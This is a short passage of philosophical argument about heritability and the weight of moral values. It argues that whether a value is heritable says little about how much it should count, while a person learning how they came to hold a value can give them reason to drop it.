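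The argument also applies more to values that evolution gave everyone than to genetic differences in values between people. If everyone wanted retribution to the same degree, that desire would have a heritability of zero even though evolution produced it. If some people want retribution more than others for genetic reasons, the difference may come from genetic variants that selection hardly affected. We would then have no evolutionary reason to trust the harsher people more than the milder ones, or the reverse.

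Heritability is a poor basis for deciding how much a value should count. The heritability of views on the death penalty describes the differences between supporters and opponents, so it doesn't show that one side's view is more genetic than the other's. A rule that gave heritable values more weight would count views on the death penalty more than party affiliation, which was less heritable among the Virginia twins, but it wouldn't favor either side of the death penalty debate. The weights would also depend on how much schools and news varied from person to person.

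How a person came to hold a value can still matter. A woman who thinks daughters should inherit less only because her family hid every other view from her might drop the idea if she found out what they had done. A quick-tempered man might stop trusting his wish for harsh criminal sentences if he decided it came from his temper. In both cases, the reason to give the value less weight is that its holder would reject it on learning where it came from. This applies equally to learned values and to those that genes influence.
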